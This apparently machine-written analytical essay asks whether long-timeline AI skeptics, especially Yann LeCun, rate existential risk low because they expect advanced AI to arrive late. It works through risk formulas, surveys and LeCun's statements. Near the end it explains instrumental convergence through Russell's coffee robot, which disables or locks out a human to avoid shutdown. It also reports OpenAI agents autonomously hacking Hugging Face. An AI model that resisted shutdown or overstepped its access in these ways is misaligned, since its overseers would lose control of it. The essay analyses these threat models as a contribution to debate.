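# Do long-timeline skeptics rate AI risk low because advanced AI is far off?

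## How a low risk estimate can depend on a late arrival date

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about when machines will match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, a level most writers call human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also disagree about what would follow. Some think that human-level AI, or a later superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at those tasks), could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others put the chance of such a disaster close to zero.

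A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive. Several prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, have combined a late timeline with a low estimate of existential risk. A long-timeline skeptic is someone who expects a later arrival than most of the field does at the time and rates the existential risk low.

A low risk estimate can follow from a late arrival date, because advanced AI cannot kill anyone this century if nobody builds it this century. But a researcher may also rate the risk low because they believe that engineers will keep control of what they build, or that a machine would have no motive to harm people, and neither belief depends on a date. Timelines have shortened a good deal in recent years, so an estimate that was low because advanced AI seemed far off should have risen. If the estimates were low for other reasons, agreement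 about the date would not settle most of the argument about risk.

### The formula and a worked example

An overall risk estimate is the probability that AI causes a stated disaster by a stated date, whether or not advanced AI has arrived by then. A conditional risk estimate is the probability of the same disaster on the assumption that advanced AI does arrive by that date. If nothing short of advanced AI could cause the disaster, a simple product links the two:

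overall risk by date T = probability of arrival by T × conditional risk by T

The multiplication rule holds even if the two factors depend on each other. Because it holds for any numbers, it doesn't support any particular estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the same rule to combine the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that humanity never recovers from it, and describes the result as "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate or causal proof".

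Less advanced AI could also do harm, so a full version of the formula adds a second term, the probability that advanced AI does not arrive multiplied by the risk without it. This term is probably small for extinction, the death of all humans, but it may not be for catastrophe, meaning very large harm that humanity survives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists dangers that include easier design of biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and neither obviously requires human-level AI. Someone with a long timeline can therefore consistently be alarmed about catastrophe while staying calm about extinction.

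Suppose three people forecast the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Skeptic X thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive by then but would be dangerous if it did. Skeptic Y thinks it is likely to arrive by then and would be fairly safe. The third, a worried forecaster, thinks it is likely to arrive by then and would be dangerous.

| | Chance of arrival by 2100 | Conditional risk | Overall risk | Overall risk if arrival became certain | Share of the gap with the worried forecaster that timelines explain |
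|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic X | 5% | 20% | 1% | 20% | about 97% |
| Skeptic Y | 80% | 1.25% | 1% | 1.25% | about 4% |
| Worried forecaster | 90% | 22% | about 20% | 22% | – |

In an interview, X and Y would both put AI risk at about 1%. If they and the worried forecaster all accepted that human-level AI will certainly arrive by 2100, X's estimate would rise to 20%, nearly matching the worried forecaster's, while Y's would change by a quarter of a percentage point.

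The last column comes from a calculation on a log scale. The worried forecaster's overall estimate (19.8% before rounding) is 19.8 times X's. This factor is the product of two ratios: 90/5 = 18 for the chance of arrival and 22/20 = 1.1 for the conditional risk. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each ratio has a definite share of the total. For X, the timeline's share is log 18 / log 19.8, or about 97%. For Y, the ratios are 90/80 = 1.125 and 22/1.25 = 17.6, so the timeline's share is log 1.125 / log 19.8, or about 4%. In percentage points, the shares would depend on which input changed first. For X, the timeline would account for about 90% of the gap if it changed first, raising the estimate from 1% to 18%, and more than 99% if the conditional risk changed first.

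The worried forecaster is not extreme. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, put the risk at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk put it at up to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

### Four ways in which distance can matter

Skeptic X illustrates the most direct connection. The later X expects human-level AI to arrive, the smaller the chance that it arrives before the date in the question. This lowers X's overall risk estimate but not the estimate conditional on arrival. The effect depends on the question having an end date. If X were asked about extinction at any time in the future, expecting AI to arrive late would not lower the estimate, though expecting it never to arrive would.

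How much a distant arrival date lowers a risk estimate therefore depends on the period the estimate covers as well as on the timeline. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Oxford researcher Toby Ord gave a personal forecast for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims went wrong. Ord's median year is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. That implies about a 90% chance of arrival within a century, so distance can hardly lower a risk estimate for the whole century. It still greatly lowers an estimate for the next five years, because Ord sees only about a one in five chance of arrival in that time.

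Distance can also reduce the conditional risk, because a late arrival leaves more time to prepare. The forecaster Eli Lifland put numbers on this under the username elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*. Lifland estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe separately for each period in which AGI might arrive, with the chance of arrival in that period alongside:

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in the period | Risk given that arrival |
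|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying the figures in each row and adding the products gives an overall risk of 50.45%. The chances of arrival sum to 100%, so Lifland assumes that AGI will come eventually, and the date matters only through its effect on the conditional risk. That risk falls by a factor of only 1.4 from the earliest period to the latest, whereas the worried forecaster's chance of arrival is 18 times Skeptic X's.

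Lifland's reasons for such a gentle slope concern alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. If alignment turns out to be easy, extra years hardly matter. If it takes hard technical work, extra years allow the field to grow, though researchers may still lack the strong systems they would most like to study. If success requires governments and companies to coordinate, a delay could bring more warning signs, or it could let developers who care less about safety take the lead. Ord also describes both benefits and drawbacks of delay. AI governance grew from almost nothing into a field with hundreds of practitioners in about ten years, which suggests that time is useful. But by 2035, people who warn of AI risk may have lost credibility because the events they warned about had not happened.

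A separate argument from distance is that safety work cannot usefully begin while nobody knows what an advanced system will look like, because there is no design to make safe. Ord recalls that people with long timelines used to say "it is premature to do any work related to controlling advanced AI". This argument does not imply any particular probability of disaster. A person could think a disaster quite possible in the end and still regard present safety research as wasted effort. In a short interview, though, "we should not worry about this yet" sounds much like "this will not happen", so a reader who wants to know somebody's risk estimate has to keep the two apart. The argument also no longer applies once there are designs to examine.

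The remaining possibility is that one belief leads to both the late date and the low risk estimate, without either causing the other. Someone may regard large language models (LLMs), the systems trained to predict text that underlie today's leading AI models and agents, as elaborate software with no aims of their own. That person may conclude both that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI and that such software is no threat. LeCun may be an example, since he thinks that LLMs are the wrong design and that a better one would be controllable.

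Survey evidence suggests that people often hold these beliefs together. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. Field reports that 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and that this belief correlated highly with others. The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that users can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation.

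These results are limited evidence on this question, partly because only about 10% of the people Field wrote to replied. Field's diagram of the strongest correlations includes five statements about AI, but not the one about distance. That statement also combines a forecast ("too far away") with a judgement about priorities ("to be worth worrying about"), so we can't infer a probability from agreement with it. And a correlation would look the same whether believing AI is far off caused the lack of worry or seeing AI as a tool caused both. Field points to unfamiliarity as another possible cause. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Across the sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the claim that agents with very different goals all have reason to seek survival, resources and power.

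### Three tests

A skeptic who says only that "it is decades away" is giving timing as the reason for a low risk estimate. If the skeptic adds that "in any case we will design it to obey," that second reason would still apply if advanced AI arrived sooner. Much depends on whether the skeptic treats timing as the main point or mentions it in passing.

A better guide is how a skeptic answers the question "What if advanced AI came soon?" This comes close to asking for the conditional risk directly, and X and Y would answer it very differently. A few studies have asked groups of forecasters a version of it with a fixed arrival date. Individual skeptics have seldom been asked it so plainly, but many have given what amounts to an answer, for instance by describing how they expect human-level AI to behave once it exists.

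Even when a skeptic says clearly how risky AI would be if it arrived early, the answer needs careful reading, because supposing an early arrival changes more than the date. It removes years of preparation, and it may also undermine the belief that made the timeline long. If human-level AI came out of LLMs next year, a person who had thought LLMs incapable of it would have been badly wrong about the technology, and might reasonably lose confidence that such systems are harmless. Their risk estimate would then jump, even though a late arrival date had never been the reason it was low. An estimate that stays low on the supposition of early arrival is therefore stronger evidence that it didn't depend on a late date than an estimate that jumps is evidence that it did.

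The last test is whether a person's view of the risk changed when their timeline did. If Skeptic X's chance of arrival by 2100 rises from 5% to 50% and nothing else changes, X's overall risk estimate rises from 1% to 10%, which should be noticeable in how X talks about the risk. Skeptic Y already puts the chance of arrival at 80%, so a shorter timeline can't raise Y's estimate much. The test is hard to apply because people also gained experience with capable AI systems during the years when timelines shortened. That experience could have raised or lowered their estimate of the risk if advanced AI arrives. Someone's overall estimate may therefore have stayed steady because a shorter timeline raised it and a lower conditional estimate offset the increase.

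The same test applies to people on the worried side. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, from late 2025, reports interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most of them said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the previous year, and they remained as committed as before. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". This weakly supports the idea that their concern depends mostly on their conditional estimates. The evidence is weak because a slight delay that took the worried forecaster's chance of arrival by 2100 from 90% to 88% would lower the overall risk only from 19.8% to 19.4%, a change too small to notice in an interview.

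### What public statements cannot show

Most of the evidence about named skeptics comes from interviews, talks and social media posts, which have several weaknesses as records of what a person believes.

Estimates of AI risk do not all refer to the same disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI disaster, that run from 10% to 99.9%, and warns that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Among the best-known figures, Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that humanity would survive.

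People also forecast different milestones. Field's survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Other forecasters ask when AI could do all remote work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six possible endpoints for a timeline, from the development of a system with particular capabilities to the death of every human. A skeptic who says "not for decades" may have a more demanding milestone in mind than the critic who says "within five years", and the two could agree about nearly everything that will happen in between.

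Public statements also rarely contain both factors of the formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of disaster into four factors and notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate them. The paper lists LeCun's name beside a row labeled "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", with 0.5 for one factor and 0.01 for each of the other three, but these numbers are the paper's own illustration. Anyone who fills in the factors for a person who has never stated them likewise risks attributing views to that person that they don't hold.

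What people say in public may differ from what they think, even when they aren't being dishonest. In the *Broad Timelines* discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter explained that the probabilities they state give less weight to other experts' views than their full judgement does, so that forecasters don't end up copying one another in a circle. The commenter thought the difference was small, but it could be larger for someone who speaks for a company or is involved in a public dispute.

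The hardest problem is that people's stated reasons for an estimate may not be its real causes. Heninger (2022), in *Against a general factor of doom*, suggested that people may first settle on how gloomy they feel about a subject and then answer each question to match. The idea came from a survey of climate experts, in which those who expected severe damage and had little faith in current efforts were also more opposed to geoengineering, though one might expect them to be more open to it. If AI researchers do the same, an optimist will say both that AGI is far off and that it will be safe, and will offer sincere arguments for each, even though both beliefs come from their general optimism.

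Heninger presents this as a guess and admits to having no good evidence for it. A quick check of a large 2022 survey of machine learning researchers did not support it. Heninger compared three pairs of answers, including the probability of human-level AI within ten years and the probability of extinction through loss of control, and none of the pairs looked correlated. This suggests that timelines and risk estimates are only loosely linked among researchers at large, though it was a spot check by eye. One reply to Heninger objected that the answers ought to correlate for good reasons, since a shorter timeline leaves the world less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. So even a strong correlation would not show that a mood caused it.

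### How far "long" timelines have shrunk

Timelines have shortened enough to test whether risk views moved with them. Helen Toner (2025), a former board member of the AI company OpenAI, describes the change in a *Rising Tide* essay whose subtitle calls the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "jarring". She recalls that before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, "short timelines" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. Even that was a bold claim, and in 2016 one writer spent 8,500 words arguing for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. People with long timelines answered that there was no evidence such AI would arrive in, say, the next 30 years, and that attention should go to present problems such as bias and surveillance.

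Toner thinks this debate made sense whichever side was right, because preparing for the technology was a waste of time if it was not coming. The old long-timeline position relied on distance in at least two ways, since distance made arrival unlikely within the period that mattered and made preparation premature. By 2025, according to Ord's summary of the essay, many staunch proponents of long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, a range that used to count as short. Ord adds that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period.

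A reader of Toner's essay objected that this describes only technology circles. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The objection is fair about the wider scientific world but applies less to the well-known skeptics. Nearly all of them work in AI or write about it, so the shift might be expected to reach their forecasts.

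Timelines have shortened again since then. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz agreed that timelines had shortened but put the odds of an AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than even. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote of great changes that "may well happen within months rather than years". These forecasters are at the early end of the range, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly every group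 had expected too little, especially superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events).

"Long" is therefore relative, and someone who forecast 2040 would have counted as an enthusiast in 2016 but counts as a skeptic today. Ord's example of a long timeline in 2026 comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. With that median, the formula's chance of arrival by 2100 is at least 50%, so Skeptic X's conditional risk of 20% would give an overall risk of at least 10%. Anyone who accepts such a timeline and still puts the century's risk at 1% must put the conditional risk at 2% or less, which is close to Skeptic Y's position.

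## Yann LeCun's arrival dates and risk statements, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award, often called computer science's Nobel Prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio later became deeply worried about AI, but LeCun did not. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build an alternative to LLMs. He has often discussed when human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so readers can check whether one view changed with the other.

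The evidence varies in quality. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, and a Dailymotion transcript of an appearance in Delhi in February 2026 include both LeCun's own words and the questions he was answering. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quoted LeCun's remarks on risk at a Paris press event but only paraphrased his remark about dates. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quote him at greater length than Taylor does.

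The weakest source, BestHub's *Yann LeCun Discusses AI, Self‑Supervised Learning, and the Future of AGI*, covers the most surprising forecast. It summarises an interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, apparently from late 2024, but does not quote the forecast. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) is a short description of a podcast episode. Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), in English, and 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), in Korean, both report LeCun's remarks in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Quotations from the Korean report are translations, so little should depend on their exact wording.

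| Date and source | On arrival | On risk |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Taylor | "No question" that machines will outsmart people, but not for many years | The idea of a grave threat to humanity is "preposterously ridiculous" |
| March 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast | "At least a decade and probably much more" | Disaster scenarios rest on assumptions that are "mostly false" |
| Late 2024, BestHub | AGI in 5 to 10 years | – |
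| December 2025, The Information Bottleneck | Scaling up LLMs will never lead to superintelligence, and the hardest step is reaching the level of a dog | – |
| February 2026, Dailymotion | The smartest mind humanity has known will come "possibly not" in LeCun's lifetime | – |
| April 2026, Brown University | At the very best, a good path to human-level AI within five years | Present agents that cannot predict the results of their actions "might be dangerous" |
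| 1 October 2026, Forlini | – | Not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity |
| 12 October 2026, Nam and 박 | A "huge gap" remains between understanding language and understanding the real world | An AI takeover is science fiction |

### What the dates refer to

The dates in the arrival column look erratic when read in order. LeCun seems to move from "many years" to more than a decade, then to as little as five years, and then to a date he may not live to see. BestHub describes the third estimate as a revision of his earlier predictions of decades, and as bringing him into line with other futurists. Little more than a year later, his estimate was far from that of at least one of them, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Altman told the Delhi summit that early versions of true superintelligence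 might be only a couple of years away.

Much of the apparent change in LeCun's dates comes from comparing forecasts of different things. In Delhi the interviewer asked whether people were on a path to creating "the smartest mind that humanity has ever known", and whether it would happen "in our lifetime". LeCun answered, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine." He was talking about superintelligence, or something close to it. Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026) reported the same appearance under a headline about human-level AI. A reader who treated these as the same forecast would conclude that LeCun had pushed human-level AI decades further away, which the transcript doesn't show.

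LeCun's vocabulary also makes his arrival dates hard to compare. He dislikes the term AGI because he regards human intelligence as specialised, and he said in a Paris talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that his team at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence". In the Fridman interview he said that intelligence is a collection of skills and that nobody can rank two very different minds on one scale. On that view, there is no single threshold to put a date on. The December 2025 milestone, a dog's level of intelligence, is yet another target.

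The entries also mix best cases with expectations. "At least a decade" is a lower limit. At Brown, LeCun said that in the best case, researchers would take five years to become convinced that they were on a good path, and would "not yet" have human-level intelligence by then. He added that the task was "almost certainly much harder than we think", as it had always proved to be in 70 years of AI research.

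LeCun's March 2024 forecast shows most clearly how he arrives at a date. He listed the parts a human-level system would need: learning how the world works from video, a large memory, reasoning, and planning at several levels of detail. He expected each to take a while to develop, and getting them to work together to take longer. He then added time for problems nobody had yet run into. He also saw hardware as an obstacle, at least to making such systems common, and estimated that matching the computing power of a human brain would take something like 100,000 to a million of the chips then in use.

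Nearly everything in the column would fit a single steady forecast that human-level AI is unlikely before the mid-2030s and more likely than not by about 2050, with superintelligence some time later. LeCun was 65 when he spoke in Delhi and could expect to live roughly another 20 years, so "possibly not in mine" is consistent with that forecast. Only the 5 to 10 years from the Kamath interview is hard to reconcile with it, unless he meant that as what might happen if all went well. The late 2024 change may therefore have been a real but temporary shortening of his timeline, or a best case whose qualifications the summary omitted.

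### Did the risk view move?

LeCun's statements about risk hardly changed over this period. In June 2023 he rejected the idea of a grave threat as ridiculous, in March 2024 he said the scenarios rested on false assumptions, and in October 2026 he told Forlini he was not at all worried about extinction. In late 2024 he appeared to shorten his expected arrival date from more than ten years away to less than ten. If that change was real, and he had been calm because advanced AI was far off, his estimate of the risk for the coming decade should have risen several times over, but he was as dismissive afterward as before.

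This is weak evidence. The change in his predicted dates may not have happened, and the later risk statement came almost two years afterwards, when he was again predicting later dates. His wording could also hide a change in his risk estimate, since someone who went from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 could call the risk ridiculous both times.

LeCun's statements about eventual arrival are better evidence. He has never suggested that machines will stay below human level. In Paris he had no doubt that they would outsmart people, and in Delhi he said that AI surpassing human intelligence in all domains "will happen at some point". A 20-year-old student in the Delhi audience could expect to live into the 2080s, so the forecast leaves a good chance of superintelligence this century.

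That limits how much distance can lower a risk estimate for the century. The risk conditional on arrival is the overall estimate divided by the chance of arrival. If LeCun thinks arrival by 2100 is at least as likely as not, his conditional risk is at most double his overall estimate. If he thinks the chance is one in four, it is four times that estimate. He has published no probabilities, but a risk too small to worry about is still small after being doubled or quadrupled, and far below the 10% to 20% that Hinton has given. Over a hundred years, LeCun resembles Skeptic Y, who expects advanced AI to arrive and to be fairly safe.

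Over a ten-year horizon, however, someone who expects no human-level AI before the mid-2030s has sufficient reason not to fear extinction, whatever they think of that AI's safety. Forlini's interview took place during a public argument about that period. A former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher had written that employees at those companies believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LeCun's dismissal of such a warning could rest on his timeline alone.

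LeCun doesn't usually argue that AI risk is low because advanced AI is far off. Fridman asked him why AGI wasn't coming soon and, a few minutes later, why the "AI doomers" were wrong. LeCun answered the second question by saying that AI would arrive gradually, that engineers would build in guardrails, that safe systems could fight rogue ones, and that machines would have no desire to dominate. He didn't repeat the forecast of a decade or more that he had just given, and none of these arguments depends on how many years away human-level AI is. The first concerns how quickly AI passes from an animal's level to a human's and beyond, which could be slow whether it began in 2027 or 2057.

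LeCun's argument in Paris depended more on advanced AI being far off. He compared asking how to make AI safe to asking in 1930, before anyone had invented the turbojet, how to make one safe. This is a version of the argument that safety work is premature. It explains why nobody can yet describe the safety features of human-level AI, but not why we should expect engineers to find them in time. For that, LeCun relied on the fact that turbojets did become very reliable, and on a promise about how people would behave: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

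### What happened in 2026

The advances of 2026 are a second, harder test because they came from the kind of system that LeCun considers a dead end. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a mapping built from polynomials can be reversed. Fortune (2026) placed both in a run of results that began in mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In about a year, AI had gone from solving competition problems for teenagers to settling questions that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades.

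Software changed as much. AI agents were carrying out long programming tasks with little supervision, and in July OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames poor human oversight and badly built containment, but whoever was at fault, breaking into another company's systems takes considerable ability.

LeCun's description of what LLMs can do has changed. In March 2024 he told Fridman that they "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". In a 2025 interview, translated in Roger's Note's *Yann LeCun* (2025), he called them useful, particularly as coding assistants, but not yet fully reliable as agents. By February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), he was describing them as advanced information retrieval outside narrow domains, while granting that they win mathematical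 Olympiads. In Seoul, 박 reports, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

This is a large concession, because it implies that in two fields AI does more than repeat what people know. In mathematics, LeCun may have conceded more than some people who build the systems. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge in August, said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". But LeCun did not change his conclusion. In the same remarks, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that because progress comes gradually in many fields, an all-powerful AI cannot suddenly appear and take over.

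### Why LeCun sets mathematics and software aside

The exemption draws on an argument LeCun has long used, so it would be unfair to treat it as an excuse invented after the results came in. The argument is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that some tasks are hard for people but easy for computers, and others the reverse. In the Fridman interview, LeCun gave chess and solving integrals as examples of tasks that are easy for computers, and driving and picking up objects as examples of tasks that are hard for them. In Seoul, according to Nam, he explained that LLMs excel where sequences are predictable, as in code and mathematics, and that most information about the real world is much less predictable.

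His tests for human-level AI have also stayed the same, and by those tests it was little closer in 2026. In 2024 he asked why no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear the table and fill the dishwasher like a 10-year-old. He used the teenage driver again in Delhi. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul that AI could prove theorems while robots still struggled with household chores that a 10-year-old manages without training.

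But the category of tasks that are "easy for computers" has had to expand. Computers can solve many integrals by following known procedures, but no known procedure led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. If original mathematics counts as easy for computers, as chess does, then the category includes some of the hardest intellectual work that people do, and it may turn out to include other kinds of work too.

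A more serious objection is that mathematics and software, which largely make up AI research, matter most to many of the people who are worried. The short timelines of Lifland and colleagues depend on AI taking over a company's research, which requires no physical skill. An AI that attacked computer networks would also work entirely in software. LeCun's tests are good ones for human-level AI that includes physical skill, but an AI could fail them all and still be dangerous.

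LeCun's answer, given in Seoul, is that a system must be able to predict the effects of its actions whether it acts in the digital or the physical world. He has argued that LLMs cannot do this. His argument looks weaker after 2026 than it did before as a forecast of what agents built on LLMs can accomplish, but it is just as strong as a warning about their safety. At Brown, he said that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. By his own account, the flaw that leads him to expect a late arrival is also a source of risk in the systems people use now.

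### Two readings

LeCun's conclusion stayed the same, perhaps because his view of the risk never depended on when advanced AI would arrive. The reasons he gave Fridman support this, as does his certainty that machines will eventually surpass people. If so, the achievements of 2026 gave him no reason to change his view, because faster progress does not make a controllable machine harder to control.

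LeCun's continued calm may also mean that he doesn't accept that the date has moved. In that case, his calm in 2026 is little evidence of whether it depends on advanced AI being far off. Someone who was calm only for that reason would also have stayed calm if they saw no reason to shorten their timeline, and LeCun evidently saw none. In March, ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reported his view that even the most sophisticated LLMs cannot match a cat's intelligence. His remark in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity is also about the limits of current systems. It will stop being true at some point if, as he believes, machines will one day surpass people.

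How firmly LeCun holds to his view of LLMs is clear from a calculation he has repeated for years, which compares the text used to train an LLM with what a young child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported a version of it on 30 November from an interview clip that it describes as recent. The inputs differ a good deal from those he gave Fridman:

| | March 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast | Reported November 2026, IT之家 |
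|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) at 2 bytes each | 20 to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | About 100 terabytes |
| Flow through the optic nerve | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Total seen in 16,000 waking hours, by age four | About 1,000 terabytes | About 100 terabytes |
| Child's data compared with the LLM's | 50 times as much | About the same |

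The child has taken in 50 times as much data as the LLM in the first version, and the same amount in the second. LeCun concludes from both that training on text will never produce human-level AI. That conclusion could still hold, because he also argues that text captures only a small part of what there is to know about the world, but it would no longer rest on the amount of data. Since he kept his belief after losing a 50-fold gap in its favour, a few theorems are unlikely to change his mind.

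LeCun's claim about text also covers only systems that rely on text prediction alone, and few of the systems behind recent advances do. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), uses an LLM to write programs and then improves them through many rounds of variation and selection. Even if LeCun is right that text alone will never be enough, human-level AI could still arrive soon from an LLM combined with other methods.

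The evidence favours a combination of the two readings. LeCun dismisses extinction in the next few years largely because he believes present systems are far from human level. That belief can't justify dismissing extinction at any later time, so there he has to rely on his belief that people will control what they build. Both beliefs come partly from his view of LLMs. He expects human-level AI to come from a different design, objective-driven AI, in which a system picks its actions by minimising an explicit objective function that includes safety terms. He therefore expects the need to replace LLMs with this design both to delay human-level AI and to make it safe.

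If human-level AI grew out of LLMs within a few years, LeCun's position would therefore be weakened by more than the early date, because the AI would lack the design on which he bases much of his confidence. He told Fridman that critics who call LLMs uncontrollable are right, and in Seoul he still accepted, according to 金融界, that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them completely. Some of his reasons would remain, such as gradual progress and the absence of any drive to dominate, but he would lose the most distinctive one. The early arrival of a household robot that used his favoured design and learned chores as quickly as a child would be a better test of the first reading, because the date would have changed by his own yardstick while his main reason for expecting control still held.

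## Yann LeCun's case that advanced AI will be controllable

LeCun is calm about AI's long-run risks because he thinks people will control advanced AI. He gave most of his reasons in 2019, in a magazine article and a long public argument about it on Facebook. In 2022 he published a design for the sort of machine he had in mind.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. The two went together in our evolutionary history, they wrote, because intelligence helped primates gain rank and reproduce. But intelligence is a means of reaching goals, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one,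 and AI systems have not been through that process. A later essay, *the selfish machine*, explains that two equally smart entities could then have quite different aims, or have none and sit idle.

Zador and LeCun took their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species do fight over females, which Zador and LeCun took as a sign that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

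These examples are good evidence that an intelligent creature need not want power for its own sake. But a machine could also seek power because it was useful for another goal, and the article itself says that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This is the case that instrumental convergence describes. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the Facebook argument, in which a commenter named Elliot Olds was the first to raise it. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because a shutdown would interfere with that goal.

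### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell supported Olds with a Markov decision process small enough to solve exactly. In this kind of mathematical model, an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. Russell's robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has some probability of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot maximises its expected reward by pressing the button.

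Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before it gets there. Going straight for the coffee is then worth 0.99 on average, and pressing the button first is worth 1. If the chance were one in a million, going straight would be worth 0.999999, still less than 1. The robot needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to prefer pressing the button.

Russell said the result holds however small the human's chance of intervening is, but that is true only if pressing the button has no downside. If pressing it delayed the coffee enough to reduce its value by 2%, pressing would be worth 0.98 and the robot would leave the human alone. The example therefore matters most for very capable machines, which could take many such precautions with almost no loss. Geoffrey Hinton still relies on the same reasoning. He warned in September 2026 that AI "may derive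 subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build the machine Russell described, a superintelligent one with an open-ended objective and no safeguard terms. Adding such terms to the example shows how well this approach works and where it becomes difficult. The table includes a third option for the robot, locking the human out of the kitchen, and lists the expected value of each choice.

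| What the objective contains | Fetch the coffee directly | Switch off the human first | Lock the human out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee, minus 100 for harming a person | 0.99 | −99 | 1 |
| Coffee, minus 100 for harming or obstructing a person | 0.99 | −99 | −99 |

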